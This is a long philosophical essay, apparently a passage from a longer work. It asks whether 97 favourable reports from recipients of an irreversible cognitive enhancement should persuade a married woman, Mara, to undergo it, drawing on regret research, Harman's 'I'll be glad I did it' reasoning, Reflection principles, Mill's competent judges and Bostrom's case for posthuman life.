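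Another test of dissonance theory has participants write essays against their own opinions. In *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024), people with more choice about writing the essay changed their attitudes no more than people with less choice. The theory predicts a larger change, since they had nobody else to blame. People who wrote against their own opinions did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral, so the essays had some effect, but apparently not the one dissonance theory describes.

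An effect of this size could easily tip a close decision between two posters, but it seems far too weak to convince nine people in ten that a ruined life had improved. Mara's recipients have much more to justify than someone choosing a toaster, and the effect may grow with the stakes, but researchers can't ethically test that by breaking up marriages. There is also little evidence that the effect lasts. Izuma and Murayama discuss an experiment that measured preferences again after three years, but participants made the comparison choices three years after the original ones, so it's hard to tell what caused any difference.

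The problem with Brehm's experiment also arises at the clinic. People who chose the procedure probably wanted what it offered more than people who turned it down, so more of them would be glad of it afterwards even if choosing it didn't change how they felt about it. Their lack of regret might then be excellent evidence that the procedure suited them, but much weaker evidence that it would suit Mara.

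### Who answers

The clinic may also hear more from some recipients than from others. If it collects its reports at an anniversary dinner, it will mostly hear from people who chose to attend. Even careful researchers lose touch with people who are doing badly. Of the 71 patients whom Smith and colleagues followed after their operations, 45 returned the survey at six months. Most of the others for whom the researchers recorded a reason had withdrawn, become too ill or died. The main result held among patients who answered at both the beginning and the end, but the researchers acknowledged that these patients were healthier than ostomy patients in general.

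Mara should therefore find out what happened to the other three recipients, since the figure of 97 in 100 doesn't show this. The calculation counts them as regrets. If they had moved house and never received the questionnaire, the 97 remaining reports would favour the procedure by about 20 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1, even assuming that a harmful procedure would replace people's values. If they had killed themselves, Mara would presumably want to know that before anything else.

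### Remembering the life before

To regret a choice, a person has to compare the life she has with the one she could have had. Research on patients suggests that having lived both kinds of life, as Mara's recipients have, may not be enough to make this comparison.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients and 567 members of the public. Of the patients, 100 had since had the operation reversed and recovered normal bowel function. The survey measured how bad each group thought life with a colostomy was by time trade-off, a method that asks people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest in good health. Someone who would give up two years in ten values life with the condition at 0.8 of a healthy life.

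Former patients had lived with a colostomy, but they valued life with one much lower than current patients did, and their answers resembled those of the general public. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. The current patients could be mistaken instead, if they have talked themselves into thinking that the bag isn't so bad. Unless the two groups are using different standards, at least one of them is an unreliable guide to a life it knows from experience.

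Like the former patients, Mara's recipients are looking back at a condition they have left. They might say that ordinary human life was cramped and dull because they assume it must have been, with so little intelligence. A colostomy changes a person's body and daily routine but not her intelligence, so the patients made their judgements with the same minds they had before. Radical enhancement could make the comparison harder by changing the mind that makes it, although a much better memory might help. But a recipient could remember every conversation she had with Jonas and still not recover what made her look forward to them.

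Patients can also remember an operation as more helpful than it was. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, hernia patients remembered their symptoms before surgery as worse than they had reported at the time. They therefore overestimated their improvement by about 10 points on the symptom checklist, and gall bladder patients overestimated theirs by even more. The patients with spinal cord injuries in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* recalled a slight improvement in their health between two interviews, although the ratings they gave at the time had, if anything, declined.

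People can also misremember their past as better than it was. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an imaginary man who rates his health at five out of ten, six months after a prostate operation. He remembers his health before the operation as a nine, so he thinks he has got much worse, but his doctor's file shows that he rated it a three at the time. He had forgotten how anxious he used to be, though he insists that his other symptoms are worse now. Forgetting of this sort would create unwarranted regret, so bad memory could explain why regret is so rare among Mara's recipients only if it consistently made the old life look worse.

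### Regret in medicine and parenthood

Researchers often measure regret about medical decisions with the Decision Regret Scale. Patients rate how much they agree with five statements, such as that they made the right decision or would make the same choice again. Their answers are converted to a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. Average scores have often been low, around the mid-teens, but some decisions produce far more regret.

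People in chronic pain are one group with high scores. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* describes an online survey of 1,373 Canadians, whose average score was 28.8. About half scored above 25, which the researchers treated as an important level of regret. Respondents answered about their most difficult decision, which probably raised the figures. Those who had struggled over whether to stop a treatment had the highest average, at 41.2. In *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, 27% of patients had no regret about the radiotherapy and 39% scored above 25. In *Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret*, people receiving chemotherapy for colorectal cancer averaged 52.5.

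So people admit to regret in large numbers, even about choices they had strong reasons to defend. This supports Mara's assumption that most people would notice if a procedure had damaged something they still cared about. But the scores do not show that the choices were bad. A patient may regret radiotherapy because it was miserable, even if it saved her life. Researchers also tend to define regret more broadly than Mara's clinic does. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of regret about fertility decisions, describes regret as an emotion involving distress or remorse, though it notes that the term has no agreed definition. A patient can feel that distress without judging that she should have chosen otherwise.

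The most important difference between these patients and Mara's recipients is that people with chronic pain want relief both before and after treatment. If the treatment fails, they can recognise the failure by the standard they started with. Low regret among them would be reassuring, but it would help Mara little with a procedure that might change its recipients' standards.

Parenthood is a closer comparison because it often changes what people care about. Piotrowski's *How many parents regret having children* (2021) cites surveys from the United States and Germany in which about 7–8% of parents regretted having children. (The abstract misprinted this as "17–8%", and a *Correction* (2024) fixed it.) His own two studies, with national samples of 1,175 and 1,280 people in Poland, found a higher proportion. Parents with regrets tended to have worse health, more burnout and more difficult childhoods.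 Regret was also related to finances, marital status and having a child with special needs.

The surveys could understate regret among parents, because some will treat a question about regret as a question about whether they love their child. Even so, parents are better able than Mara's recipients to picture the alternative, because they keep roughly the minds they had before and can see how their childless friends live.

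Compared with the parenthood figures, 97 favourable reports in 100 look a little too good. Mara's recipients have gone through at least as great an upheaval as new parents, and many have lost partners and jobs, yet fewer of them have regrets. Suppose that a good enhancement would leave 7.5% of people regretting it, as parenthood seems to in the American and German surveys, while a harmful one that replaced their values would leave 5%. The clinic's 97 favourable reports would then be about four times as likely if the procedure were harmful than if it were good. There is no particular reason to expect enhancement to produce the same amount of regret as parenthood, but Mara cannot assume that less regret is always a better sign.

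### Perhaps they are right to be glad

The simplest explanation of the 97 reports is that the procedure is good. Most people who are glad they learned to read are not justifying themselves or misremembering. In Piotrowski's samples, regret was more common among parents whose lives were harder, as one would expect if people's answers depend at least partly on how things have gone. Self-justification seems too weak to explain the clinic's results, and memory errors do not all bias the reports in the same direction.

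That leaves replaced values, and a defender of the procedure can fairly ask how complete the replacement would be. Suppose a harmful procedure replaced the values of 90 of every 100 recipients but left the other ten able to recognise the harm. With the earlier probabilities, about seven of those ten would report regret, as would four or five of the other 90. Mara would expect to hear of 11 or 12 regrets, but she has heard of three. On these assumptions, the reports would favour a good procedure by about 100 to 1.

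So the sceptic needs the change of values to affect nearly everyone, and to go deep enough that hardly anyone still minds the harm. This is plausible for the pill, which has the same effect on every user, but less plausible for greater intelligence, which people would probably use in different ways. It might lead one recipient to leave her husband and help another to understand hers better. If recipients still care about honesty, their children and other people's suffering, they should regret harm to any of these, so Mara can take the absence of regret as good evidence that the procedure has not harmed them. Her marriage is the harder case, because recipients seem to have stopped minding about that sort of thing.

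### Telling the two explanations apart

The clinic could have learned much more by asking recipients to write down, before the procedure, what would make it a mistake. Suppose 40 of them had written that losing their partner would be enough. If 25 of those 40 then lost their partners and reported no regret, Mara would have 25 cases in which someone still approved of the procedure after the outcome they had feared. With such letters, the clinic would also not have to rely on recipients' memories of what they had cared about. A recipient could still say, perhaps rightly, that her letter was wrong, but she could not say that she had never cared about losing her partner.

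A temporary version of the procedure would be a more direct test. Someone could live with the enhanced mind for a month and judge it after it wore off. If her old values came back and she still thought the enhanced life was better, a change in values could not explain her approval. That would be strong evidence, especially if she immediately asked to do it again.

An unfavourable verdict would be harder to interpret. The former colostomy patients gave life with a colostomy a low value, perhaps because they misremembered it. A formerly enhanced person might similarly underrate her enhanced life because she could no longer understand its attractions. She might also never have settled into it. The patients with reversible openings did not grow more satisfied over six months, and someone who expected to lose her enhancement at the end of the month might not bother to build a life around it.

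Reports from people who had reversed a supposedly permanent enhancement would raise the same difficulties and one more. If recipients could choose whether to go back, most of those who did would be people who had disliked the enhancement. Former colostomy patients are a fairer sample than volunteers would be, because surgeons decide whether to reverse a colostomy largely on medical grounds. A clinic could get a comparable sample by setting the date of reversal in advance or drawing lots, although people who loved their new minds might not give them up when the date came.

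Mara's procedure is irreversible, so none of this is available to her. She can still compare the recipients' reports with how their lives have gone by her own present standards. If people who lost their marriages were no more likely to have regrets than people who kept them, she would have reason to think that their gladness did not depend on the things she now cares about. But only three recipients have regrets. Even if all three had left their partners, she could conclude little from it, because so many of the other 97 had left theirs too.

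## Is expected later approval a reason to choose now?

Suppose Mara is certain that she would be glad to have had the procedure, so she no longer has to estimate anything from the 97 reports. She might conclude that she should have it. People commonly reason this way, and often sensibly.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. She then imagines a couple whose deaf baby could have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will come to love the particular deaf adult their son becomes, and will be glad they left him as he was. By the same reasoning, they should decide against the implant. A fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby can also predict that she would love the child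 and not wish it away.

Harman thinks the reasoning is good in the case of the paper but bad in the case of the children, although it has the same form in both. Many deaf advocates reject her view of the implant, which she accepts is controversial. The fourteen-year-old's case illustrates the same point, and hardly anyone thinks she should go ahead.

### From being glad to choosing

The inference needs a premise connecting what a person will want with what she should want now. With Harman's premise added, Mara's argument runs:

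1. After the procedure I will prefer to have had it, and this preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what is valuable, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to have the procedure.
4. So I should have it.

Harman calls the second premise "Reflection for Desires". Strictly, the argument applies only to someone who has already decided, because before then she cannot predict which preference she will have. Mara can therefore use it to support her decision only after she has made it.

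The first premise excludes some easy cases. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices but leave her happy with them and glad she took it. Expecting to be glad would not persuade anyone to take the drug, because the gladness would be unreasonable.

The argument has another problem when a person would be glad whatever she did. If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad that she waited. It would then follow from the argument that she should both have a baby now and not have one. Mara could be in the same position. If she refuses the procedure and has a daughter with Jonas two years later, she is very unlikely to wish that she had accepted.

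Harman denies that both choices are reasonable in such cases, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited. Choosing whichever option would make one gladder does not work either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family much worse off. She would be gladder if she had the child, because she would love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she stopped at four she would be glad only in the milder way that people are glad to have been prudent.

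Harman argues that being glad of a choice is usually good evidence for it because whatever makes a person glad also made the choice a good one. Harman would be glad of an evening's work because the work was worth doing. The young mother would be glad because she loves a child who exists only because of her choice. Her love is reasonable once the child exists, but before conception there is no child to love. A preference can therefore be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person has all the relevant facts at both times, so the second premise is false.

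Harman lists several cases in which the inference fails. The later gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last is an obvious worry for Mara. After the procedure, she might struggle to wish she were her old self again, just as most adults would struggle to wish they were still ten.

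### Attachments that come afterwards

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) gives a reason to expect such cases to be common. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) describes full regret as a preference that things had gone otherwise, held so firmly that one would change the past if one could. Affirmation is the opposite preference. Wallace argues that people's attachments to those they love and to the projects that give their lives meaning commit them to affirming whatever those attachments depended on, which he calls the "affirmation dynamic". For example, a young mother who loves her child is committed to affirming the decision to conceive it, even if that decision was wrong.

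Wallace also discusses Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family and later cannot regret it. Some philosophers think his inability to regret the decision could justify it in retrospect. Wallace disagrees, and "I can't regret it" would be a poor answer to the family Gauguin abandoned.

Mara might likewise take up work that only an enhanced mind could do, and perhaps meet a partner who can understand it. She would then find it hard to wish she had refused enhancement, even if the way she left Jonas was indefensible.

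In *The View from Here*, Wallace extends the idea to historical events. Many people would never have been born without some past war or atrocity, so loving them might commit us to affirming it. One could reply that a man can love his grandchildren and still wish that the war in which his parents met had never happened. Mara needs only the weaker claim that new attachments make regret difficult.

Regret in Wallace's sense also differs from the kind the clinic is supposed to have measured. The young mother in his example might judge that she should have chosen otherwise, as the clinic's regretful recipients do, and still not wish her decision undone. If recipients thought the clinic was asking whether they would undo the procedure, some of the 97 might also think they should never have had it. The clinic would need to ask both whether they would undo the procedure and whether they think they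 should have had it.

Mara's attachments cannot be the full explanation, however, because she might be glad the morning after the procedure, before she had met anyone. Harman also describes a case of this kind, in which someone who likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being called lazy knows that the Army Reserves would make him tough and respectful, and that he would come to value the change. Harman thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is bad reasoning here too, though she admits this is less obvious.

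The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that Reflection for Desires might fail only when love is involved. Harman replies that if the general principle is false, nobody has a reason to believe it in the remaining cases. That reply seems a little hasty, since a principle can fail in one kind of case for reasons specific to that kind. A comparison with beliefs gives a better reason to doubt the principle in the army case and in Mara's.

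### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, called Reflection, about how a person should treat her own future opinions. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If Cr₀ is a person's credence now and Cr₁ is her credence later, then for any claim A:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = x) = x

Supposing that Mara will later believe a claim A to degree x, she should believe it to degree x now. If she thinks it equally likely that tomorrow she will be 90% or 30% confident that a train will run, she should be 60% confident today.

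Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, illustrates a looser version with a weather forecaster. In the evening, he announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own instructions for updating the forecast overnight would bring it below 20% by morning, whatever data came in. He should not announce 50% if he can already see that he will abandon it.

But some future opinions should not be trusted in this way. Christensen criticised the principle in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), and Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), retells Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who knows she is about to take LSQ should not become 99% confident now. Memory loss is also a problem for the principle. Someone eating spaghetti may expect to forget the meal and remember only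 that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. She will then be 10% confident that she ate spaghetti that evening, but she should not be only 10% confident while she is eating it.

Briggs proposes that a person should follow Reflection if she is certain of two things. She must be certain that she will respond to new evidence as her present credences say she should, and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Few people can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a correction for those who are not:

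Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = x) = x − D

D is the amount by which she expects her later credence to exceed what true evidence, properly weighed, would support. In Briggs's example, a magician named Persi will report the result of a coin toss so persuasively that his listener will be certain he is right. She is now 90% sure that he knows the result. If he doesn't, he will guess, with a 50% chance of being right, so his report has a 95% chance of being right. If she now supposes that he will convince her the coin landed heads, her credence in heads should be only 0.95, even though she would later be certain of it, so D is 0.05.

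### The same principle for desires

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a counterpart for desires. He takes his motto from Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien" and suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. If Des₁(X) is how strongly she wants X now, all things considered, and Des₂(X) is how strongly she will want it later, then:

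Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

E₁ is her present expectation, the average of the possible strengths of her later desire, weighted by how likely each is. The formula assumes that strengths of desire at different times can be measured on the same scale. Arntzenius takes no position on whether such comparisons make sense in general, and requires only that the equation hold under some permissible way of assigning the numbers.

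Arntzenius gives the example of a customer whose usual order is orange juice. Today she would pay ten cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead. She knows that tomorrow she will want to pay ten cents to change the order back. If she pays both times, she gets the juice she would have had anyway and is twenty cents poorer. She might foresee this and refuse to pay, but Arntzenius still finds the foreseeable switch in her preference worrying.

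Van Fraassen describes a small boy, Pierino, who thinks a block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think a marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now and buys them back next year for nine blocks, which leaves him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. These trades are plainly bad for him, but they don't show which exchange rate is right. He could avoid the loss either by adopting his future preferences early or by making sure he keeps his present ones. Mara has the same two options, so the conflict between her present and later standpoints gives her no reason to side with the later one.

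Arntzenius's principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. A person may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow, as long as she now wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. She violates the principle if she now wants a banana for that lunch but knows that tomorrow she will want an orange instead.

For his own purposes, Arntzenius needs only the weaker principle that learning new evidence should not, by itself, change a person's desires in a direction she can foresee. He finds this much more plausible. He imagines that she has a friend who shares her beliefs and values but has learned something he may not reveal, so he can only advise her what to do. She should surely follow his advice, and a future self who differs from her only in knowing more is in the friend's position. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post about these principles, sketches a proof that for someone who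 changes only by responding rationally to information, the principle for beliefs implies the one for desires. If she knows that whatever she learns will make a choice worth 80 to her, she already knows that one of the facts that would make it worth 80 is true, so it should be worth 80 to her now.

### Learning a fact and changing a value

Suppose Mara's only concern about the procedure is whether her marriage will survive it. A surviving marriage is worth 100 to her and a broken one 20, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The procedure is then worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 20), or 60, to her.

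Tomorrow she will talk to a recipient's former husband. She expects to come away thinking that her marriage has either an 80% chance or a 20% chance, and she cannot tell which. The procedure will be worth 84 to her in the first case and 36 in the second. The average is 60, which is what she thinks it is worth now.

Now suppose the procedure would make Mara mind a broken marriage less, so that a broken marriage would be worth 90 to her instead of 20. The chance that the marriage survives is still a half. Judged by her later values, the procedure is worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 90), or 95. Mara can predict this rise today, though she would have learned nothing new about Jonas, herself or marriage.

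In the conversation, Mara gets better information about something she already cares about, whereas after the procedure she cares about something different. Harman explains this difference by what beliefs and desires are for. Beliefs aim at truth, and the truth about a past event doesn't change, so a better-informed later belief is a better attempt to get the same thing right. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and what she is like, and both can change. This answers Pettit's worry because it applies to the recruit as well as to the young mother.

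It also makes Mara's certainty rather suspicious. If she expected only to learn, and knew that what she learned would make her glad, she should already want the procedure. If she doesn't want it despite this prediction, she presumably suspects that something besides learning would make her glad.

### When to defer

Mara should treat her expected approval as a reason to choose the procedure if she can expect three things:

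- **Learning.** Her judgement would change because she had learned something true.
- **Sound reasoning.** Her memory and reasoning would be no worse than they are now.
- **Recognisable values.** Her basic values, which are the ones she does not hold merely for the sake of others, would either persist or change for reasons she can recognise now.

The requirements of learning and sound reasoning exclude the cases of Persi, LSQ and the forgotten spaghetti, but Mara's predictable rise from 60 to 95 shows that these requirements are not enough. Even if her information were true and her reasoning perfect, she would still be judging the procedure by a standard that she has no present reason to accept.

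Requiring that basic values never change would be too strict, since people sometimes improve theirs. Briggs gives a related example about belief, in which an agnostic is thinking of studying at "William James University", where the professors hold that people can choose what to believe. She is 90% sure that studying there would make her believe in God. She should ignore this prediction if the university would corrupt her judgement, but take it seriously if she would learn to notice a kind of evidence she had been missing. If she expects a bit of both, she should give the prediction partial weight.

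We can treat values similarly. A man who gives no thought to farm animals might start to care about them after working on a farm. If he already thinks that suffering is bad wherever he notices it, he can understand now why the experience would change him, which he couldn't do if a hypnotist were to produce the same concern by snapping her fingers.

Mara's later approval can matter even if she can recognise the reasons now, because she can recognise a kind of reason without knowing the particular facts. For example, she already accepts that she should trust a friend less if he has been cheating her for years, but she doesn't know whether any of her friends has. She can sensibly defer to someone who would know. But if a recipient's explanation for leaving her husband is beyond Mara, Mara has no such reason to defer to her. She would have to rely on the recipient being a better judge of values,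 and greater intelligence may not have made her one.

### Three versions of the procedure

Suppose first that the clinic offers only **more knowledge**. Mara would wake up with the contents of a great library in her memory, all of it true, and would otherwise be unchanged. If she were certain she would be glad on that first morning, she should accept. She might discover something about Jonas that led her to leave him, but the same discovery would lead her to leave him now. Her approval ten years later would be weaker evidence, because it might come from attachments she had formed since the procedure.

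**More reasoning power** is harder to assess, because Mara would draw new conclusions from evidence she already had. Briggs's condition does not quite fit this case, because it requires her to respond to evidence as her present credences say she should, and a better reasoner might depart from them by correcting her mistakes. Such corrections are no reason to distrust her. If the enhanced Mara said that a proof was valid or that a business plan would fail, the present Mara should believe her. She could also defer if better reasoning showed that two of her values conflicted and she gave up the one she cared about less. She has less reason to defer if her later approval depends on no longer caring about her marriage and nothing she now accepts explains why she should stop caring.

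A third version would also **reset what she enjoys**. Some of this would be as harmless as the switch from bananas to oranges. If Mara knows that Bach will bore her next year, she should not buy a season ticket. She can decide this from her present wish to enjoy her evenings, treating her future tastes as facts to plan around. If she values her Sunday walks with Jonas only as a pleasant way to spend a morning, she could replace them with another pleasant activity. But if she values them because they are with Jonas, losing them would be just as bad even though she would stop missing them. Her later approval would count for nothing to the extent that it came from the reset.

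Mara's actual procedure probably combines these versions, and a recipient may not know which one made her glad. P3 is too broad because Mara would have good reason to trust approval that came from knowing more.

### The self-approving pill

The pill whose only effect is to make people glad they took it is a good test of these conditions. It might work by making users believe that it had done them good. That belief would be false, or at least unsupported, so they would not have learned anything. Or it might leave their beliefs alone and give them a bare preference for having taken it. Nothing they cared about beforehand would explain that preference, so it would not meet the requirement of recognisable values. Either way, the conditions correctly imply that Mara should ignore the users' approval.

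Briggs's correction gives the same result for the first kind of pill. Suppose Mara is 50% confident that the pill would do her good, and knows that if she takes it, she will be 99% confident that it did, whether or not it did. Her later confidence is then no evidence that the pill would do her good. D is 0.99 − 0.50, or 0.49, and subtracting it from her later confidence returns her to 50%.

The pill could still be worth something on a desire-satisfaction theory, which says that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Every user has at least one satisfied desire, which is to have taken the pill. Harman notes that on such a view, later satisfaction can itself make an action the right one, instead of merely being evidence that it is. But Shemmer points out in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that some people who think reasons come from desires hold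 that only present desires are a fundamental source of reasons. Even someone who counts future desires might hesitate to create one just to satisfy it.

A pill that made its users glad they took it and also cured headaches would be more like Mara's procedure. All of its users would be glad, whether or not it had cured them, but we could find out who had good reason to be by asking how often they had headaches. Similarly, Mara learns very little from a recipient who says only that she is glad. If the recipient says she found a mistake in her brother's diagnosis and he is now well, Mara can check that, and she does not need an enhanced mind to see why it matters.

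## Is the enhanced person the better judge?

A recipient could answer Mara's doubts by claiming more experience, having lived both lives when Mara has lived only one. People usually respect this kind of authority. Someone choosing between Lisbon and Leeds would rather ask a person who has lived in both than one who has never left Leeds. If the recipient is right, Mara should sometimes trust the enhanced person's judgment even when she cannot follow the reasoning behind it. P3 would then matter less, because the enhanced person could be the better judge even if the procedure produced her approval.

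### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill gave this idea its classic form in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, which MIT's *READING FOR LECTURE 2* excerpts. He wanted to rank pleasures by quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he proposed consulting people "competently acquainted with both". He considered one pleasure higher in quality if these people prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to be a fool.

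The 97 recipients have lived both lives, but Mill also requires judges to be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying, both". He knew that many people who enjoy refined pleasures when they are young later give them up for coarser ones. He explains that they have lost the capacity for the better pleasures, through lack of time or opportunity, and pursue the only ones they can still enjoy. He therefore doesn't count their preference as evidence.

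The same rule could disqualify Mara's recipients. Suppose one of them says that evenings at home with her husband were nothing compared with her present life. If she could still enjoy those evenings as much as she used to but prefers her new life, Mill should accept her verdict. But if her new mind has made them unbearable, she has lost the capacity to enjoy them. Mill was thinking of people who lose the higher pleasures, but his rule applies equally to someone who loses the simpler ones.

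A good memory would not restore the capacity. Someone who has learned Portuguese can no longer hear it as a stream of noise, however well she remembers being baffled by it. Enhanced Mara might likewise remember her Sundays with Jonas but be unable to experience them as she once did. She would still know something about both lives, while Mara now knows only one. But Mara is the better witness about her current life, and enhanced Mara's advantage would be limited to the enhanced one.

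Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, doubts that enhanced people must lose their old enjoyments. Someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg, he says, may still delight in folk songs or birdsong. He also lists conditions under which a person is most likely to remain herself through enhancement, including that she gains new capacities without sacrificing old ones and that she can still use the old ones from time to time. A recipient who met these two conditions would also have a good claim to be a competent judge in Mill's sense. Mara could therefore ask the recipients whether they still laugh at the films they used to like. The number who have left their partners gives some reason to doubt that they have kept their old enjoyments.

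Mill asks his judges which pleasure they prefer, setting aside any feeling of moral obligation. So even a perfectly qualified judge could tell Mara which life is more enjoyable, but not what she owes Jonas.

### A fully informed adviser

Some philosophers have imagined an ideal judge, since no real one exists. On a "full-information" account, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In Peter Railton's version, the informed Mara considers what she would want for the actual Mara, which may differ from what she wants for herself. For example, the informed Mara would not need to read a medical encyclopaedia, because she already knows what is in it, but she might well want the actual Mara to read one.

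On this view, Mara should ask the recipients what they would want for a married woman with an ordinary mind, instead of whether they are glad of their own choices, which they have already told her. A recipient who had been lonely before the procedure could be delighted with it and still advise Mara to refuse.

The recipients are not fully informed either. A fully informed adviser would have to know what both lives are like from the inside, and the philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that a single standpoint may not be able to include all the relevant experiences. Some experiences depend on not having had others, as hearing a joke for the first time depends on not knowing the punchline. Mara may enjoy talking to Jonas partly because she has never known better conversation, and an adviser who remembered better conversation could not enjoy talking to him in the same way.

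A defender could suppose that the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But the adviser must then compare the lives. An ordinary mind can do this for lives in Lisbon and Leeds, but it may be unable to take in memories of Mara's enhanced life. In that case the adviser would need an enhanced mind, and Mara would again be asking how her present life looks from the enhanced standpoint.

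Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the informed adviser may be too unlike the person to speak for her. Bostrom's paper unintentionally illustrates this. It opens with a remark by the philosopher George Berkeley that anyone who knew what it was to be an angel for an hour would return to this world, even to its brightest throne, with more loathing than we would feel on entering a dungeon. This may be true, but the former angel's loathing comes from the contrast with heaven. Kings who have never been angels seem to find their lives tolerable, so he would be a poor adviser to them.

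People can sometimes give good advice to someone unlike themselves. A good aunt can buy Johnny a model aeroplane kit even though aeroplanes bore her, because she understands what he gets out of them and wants him to have it. Some recipients of the enhancement might be able to advise Mara in the same way. Rosati's objection is therefore most serious for recipients who can no longer see what anyone gets out of an ordinary marriage. Sobel's objection seems harder to answer, since even a sympathetic adviser would have to compare the two lives with either an enhanced mind or an unenhanced one.

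### Bostrom's case for posthuman life

Bostrom uses the idea of a better judge to argue for enhancement. He calls a being posthuman if its capacity for health, thought or emotion is radically enhanced, as Mara's capacity for thought would be. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people to become posthuman.

His argument about cognition starts with people who already have high cognitive ability. From anecdote and his own observations, he thinks musically gifted people work harder at music than people with no ear for it, and clever people are at least as keen as others to become cleverer. To rule out money and fame as explanations, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments. He expects the most gifted to be at least as likely as the others to keep improving. Extra ability does not seem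 to lose value as people gain more of it, whereas an extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. If the people with the most ability are the best judges of the value of having more, and they want more, it would be odd if further gains became worthless just beyond the present human range.

Bostrom makes a similar argument, which he calls Millian, about longer life. Most healthy 90-year-olds want another year, and he thinks they can judge its value better than they could at 20. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom admits that people close to death could be worse judges if the fear of death is irrational.

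Bostrom cites the philosopher David Lewis for a theory on which something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. He concedes that nobody now alive meets this standard, and that the best judges available might change their minds if they came closer to it. He presents his argument as evidence that critics could overturn, for example by finding a mistake in the judges' reasoning. He notes one possible flaw himself, which is that if people become highly musical by practising, the most musical may simply be those who wanted it most to begin with.

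The idea of perfect acquaintance raises a more serious problem. Someone perfectly acquainted with heroin would know what it is like to crave it, and while she craved it she would value it very highly. People can learn through acquaintance that something is valuable, but they can also acquire a taste for it. Requiring the judge to be perfectly rational does not solve this, because a person can acquire a craving without reasoning badly. If being acquainted with the enhanced life includes having the preferences that go with it, Mara would pass the test even if the procedure had changed her values and taught her nothing about them.

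The real people Bostrom uses as judges mostly avoid this problem because their standards have hardly changed. The 90-year-old who wants another year probably wanted one at 89, and the musician cared about music before she improved. Each judges a small addition by a standard they already had. Mara is considering a much larger change, which may alter her standard.

Taking the change in small steps would not necessarily help, because Mara could approve of each step from the standpoint she had just reached, yet end up with a life she would have refused at the start. Bostrom's story of a gradual transformation shows how this might happen. In its early stages, the person thinks more clearly, feels more warmly towards loved ones and takes up the saxophone. The person also stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends to discuss weightier things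 with. Bostrom says that life has improved so far by any reasonable criteria, though the old friends might disagree.

Bostrom compares enhancement with growing up. He says that if people normally developed into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune, as we now do when a child fails to develop normal adult capacities. He is probably right, but the people making that judgement would be posthumans, so Mara would again be relying on the later standpoint.

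Another objection is that a good human life only makes sense within a human way of life. It would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, and perhaps it would not be good for a human being to become a posthuman. Bostrom replies that people differ from plants because their interests depend at least partly on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. That seems a sound reply to the clover example, but Mara would still have to decide which conditions count.

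None of this means Bostrom must tell Mara to accept. He imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most central preferences, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom agrees that becoming posthuman might then be bad for Mr Bloggs on balance, though he treats this as a special case. Mara's case may be similar, depending on how strongly Jonas objects and how much she cares.

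### Sour grapes

The recipients may also have adjusted their preferences to the options they have left. A preference formed by adjusting to what is available, or to what has already happened, is called an "adaptive preference". Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A recipient might likewise decide that marriage is overrated after her husband has married someone else.

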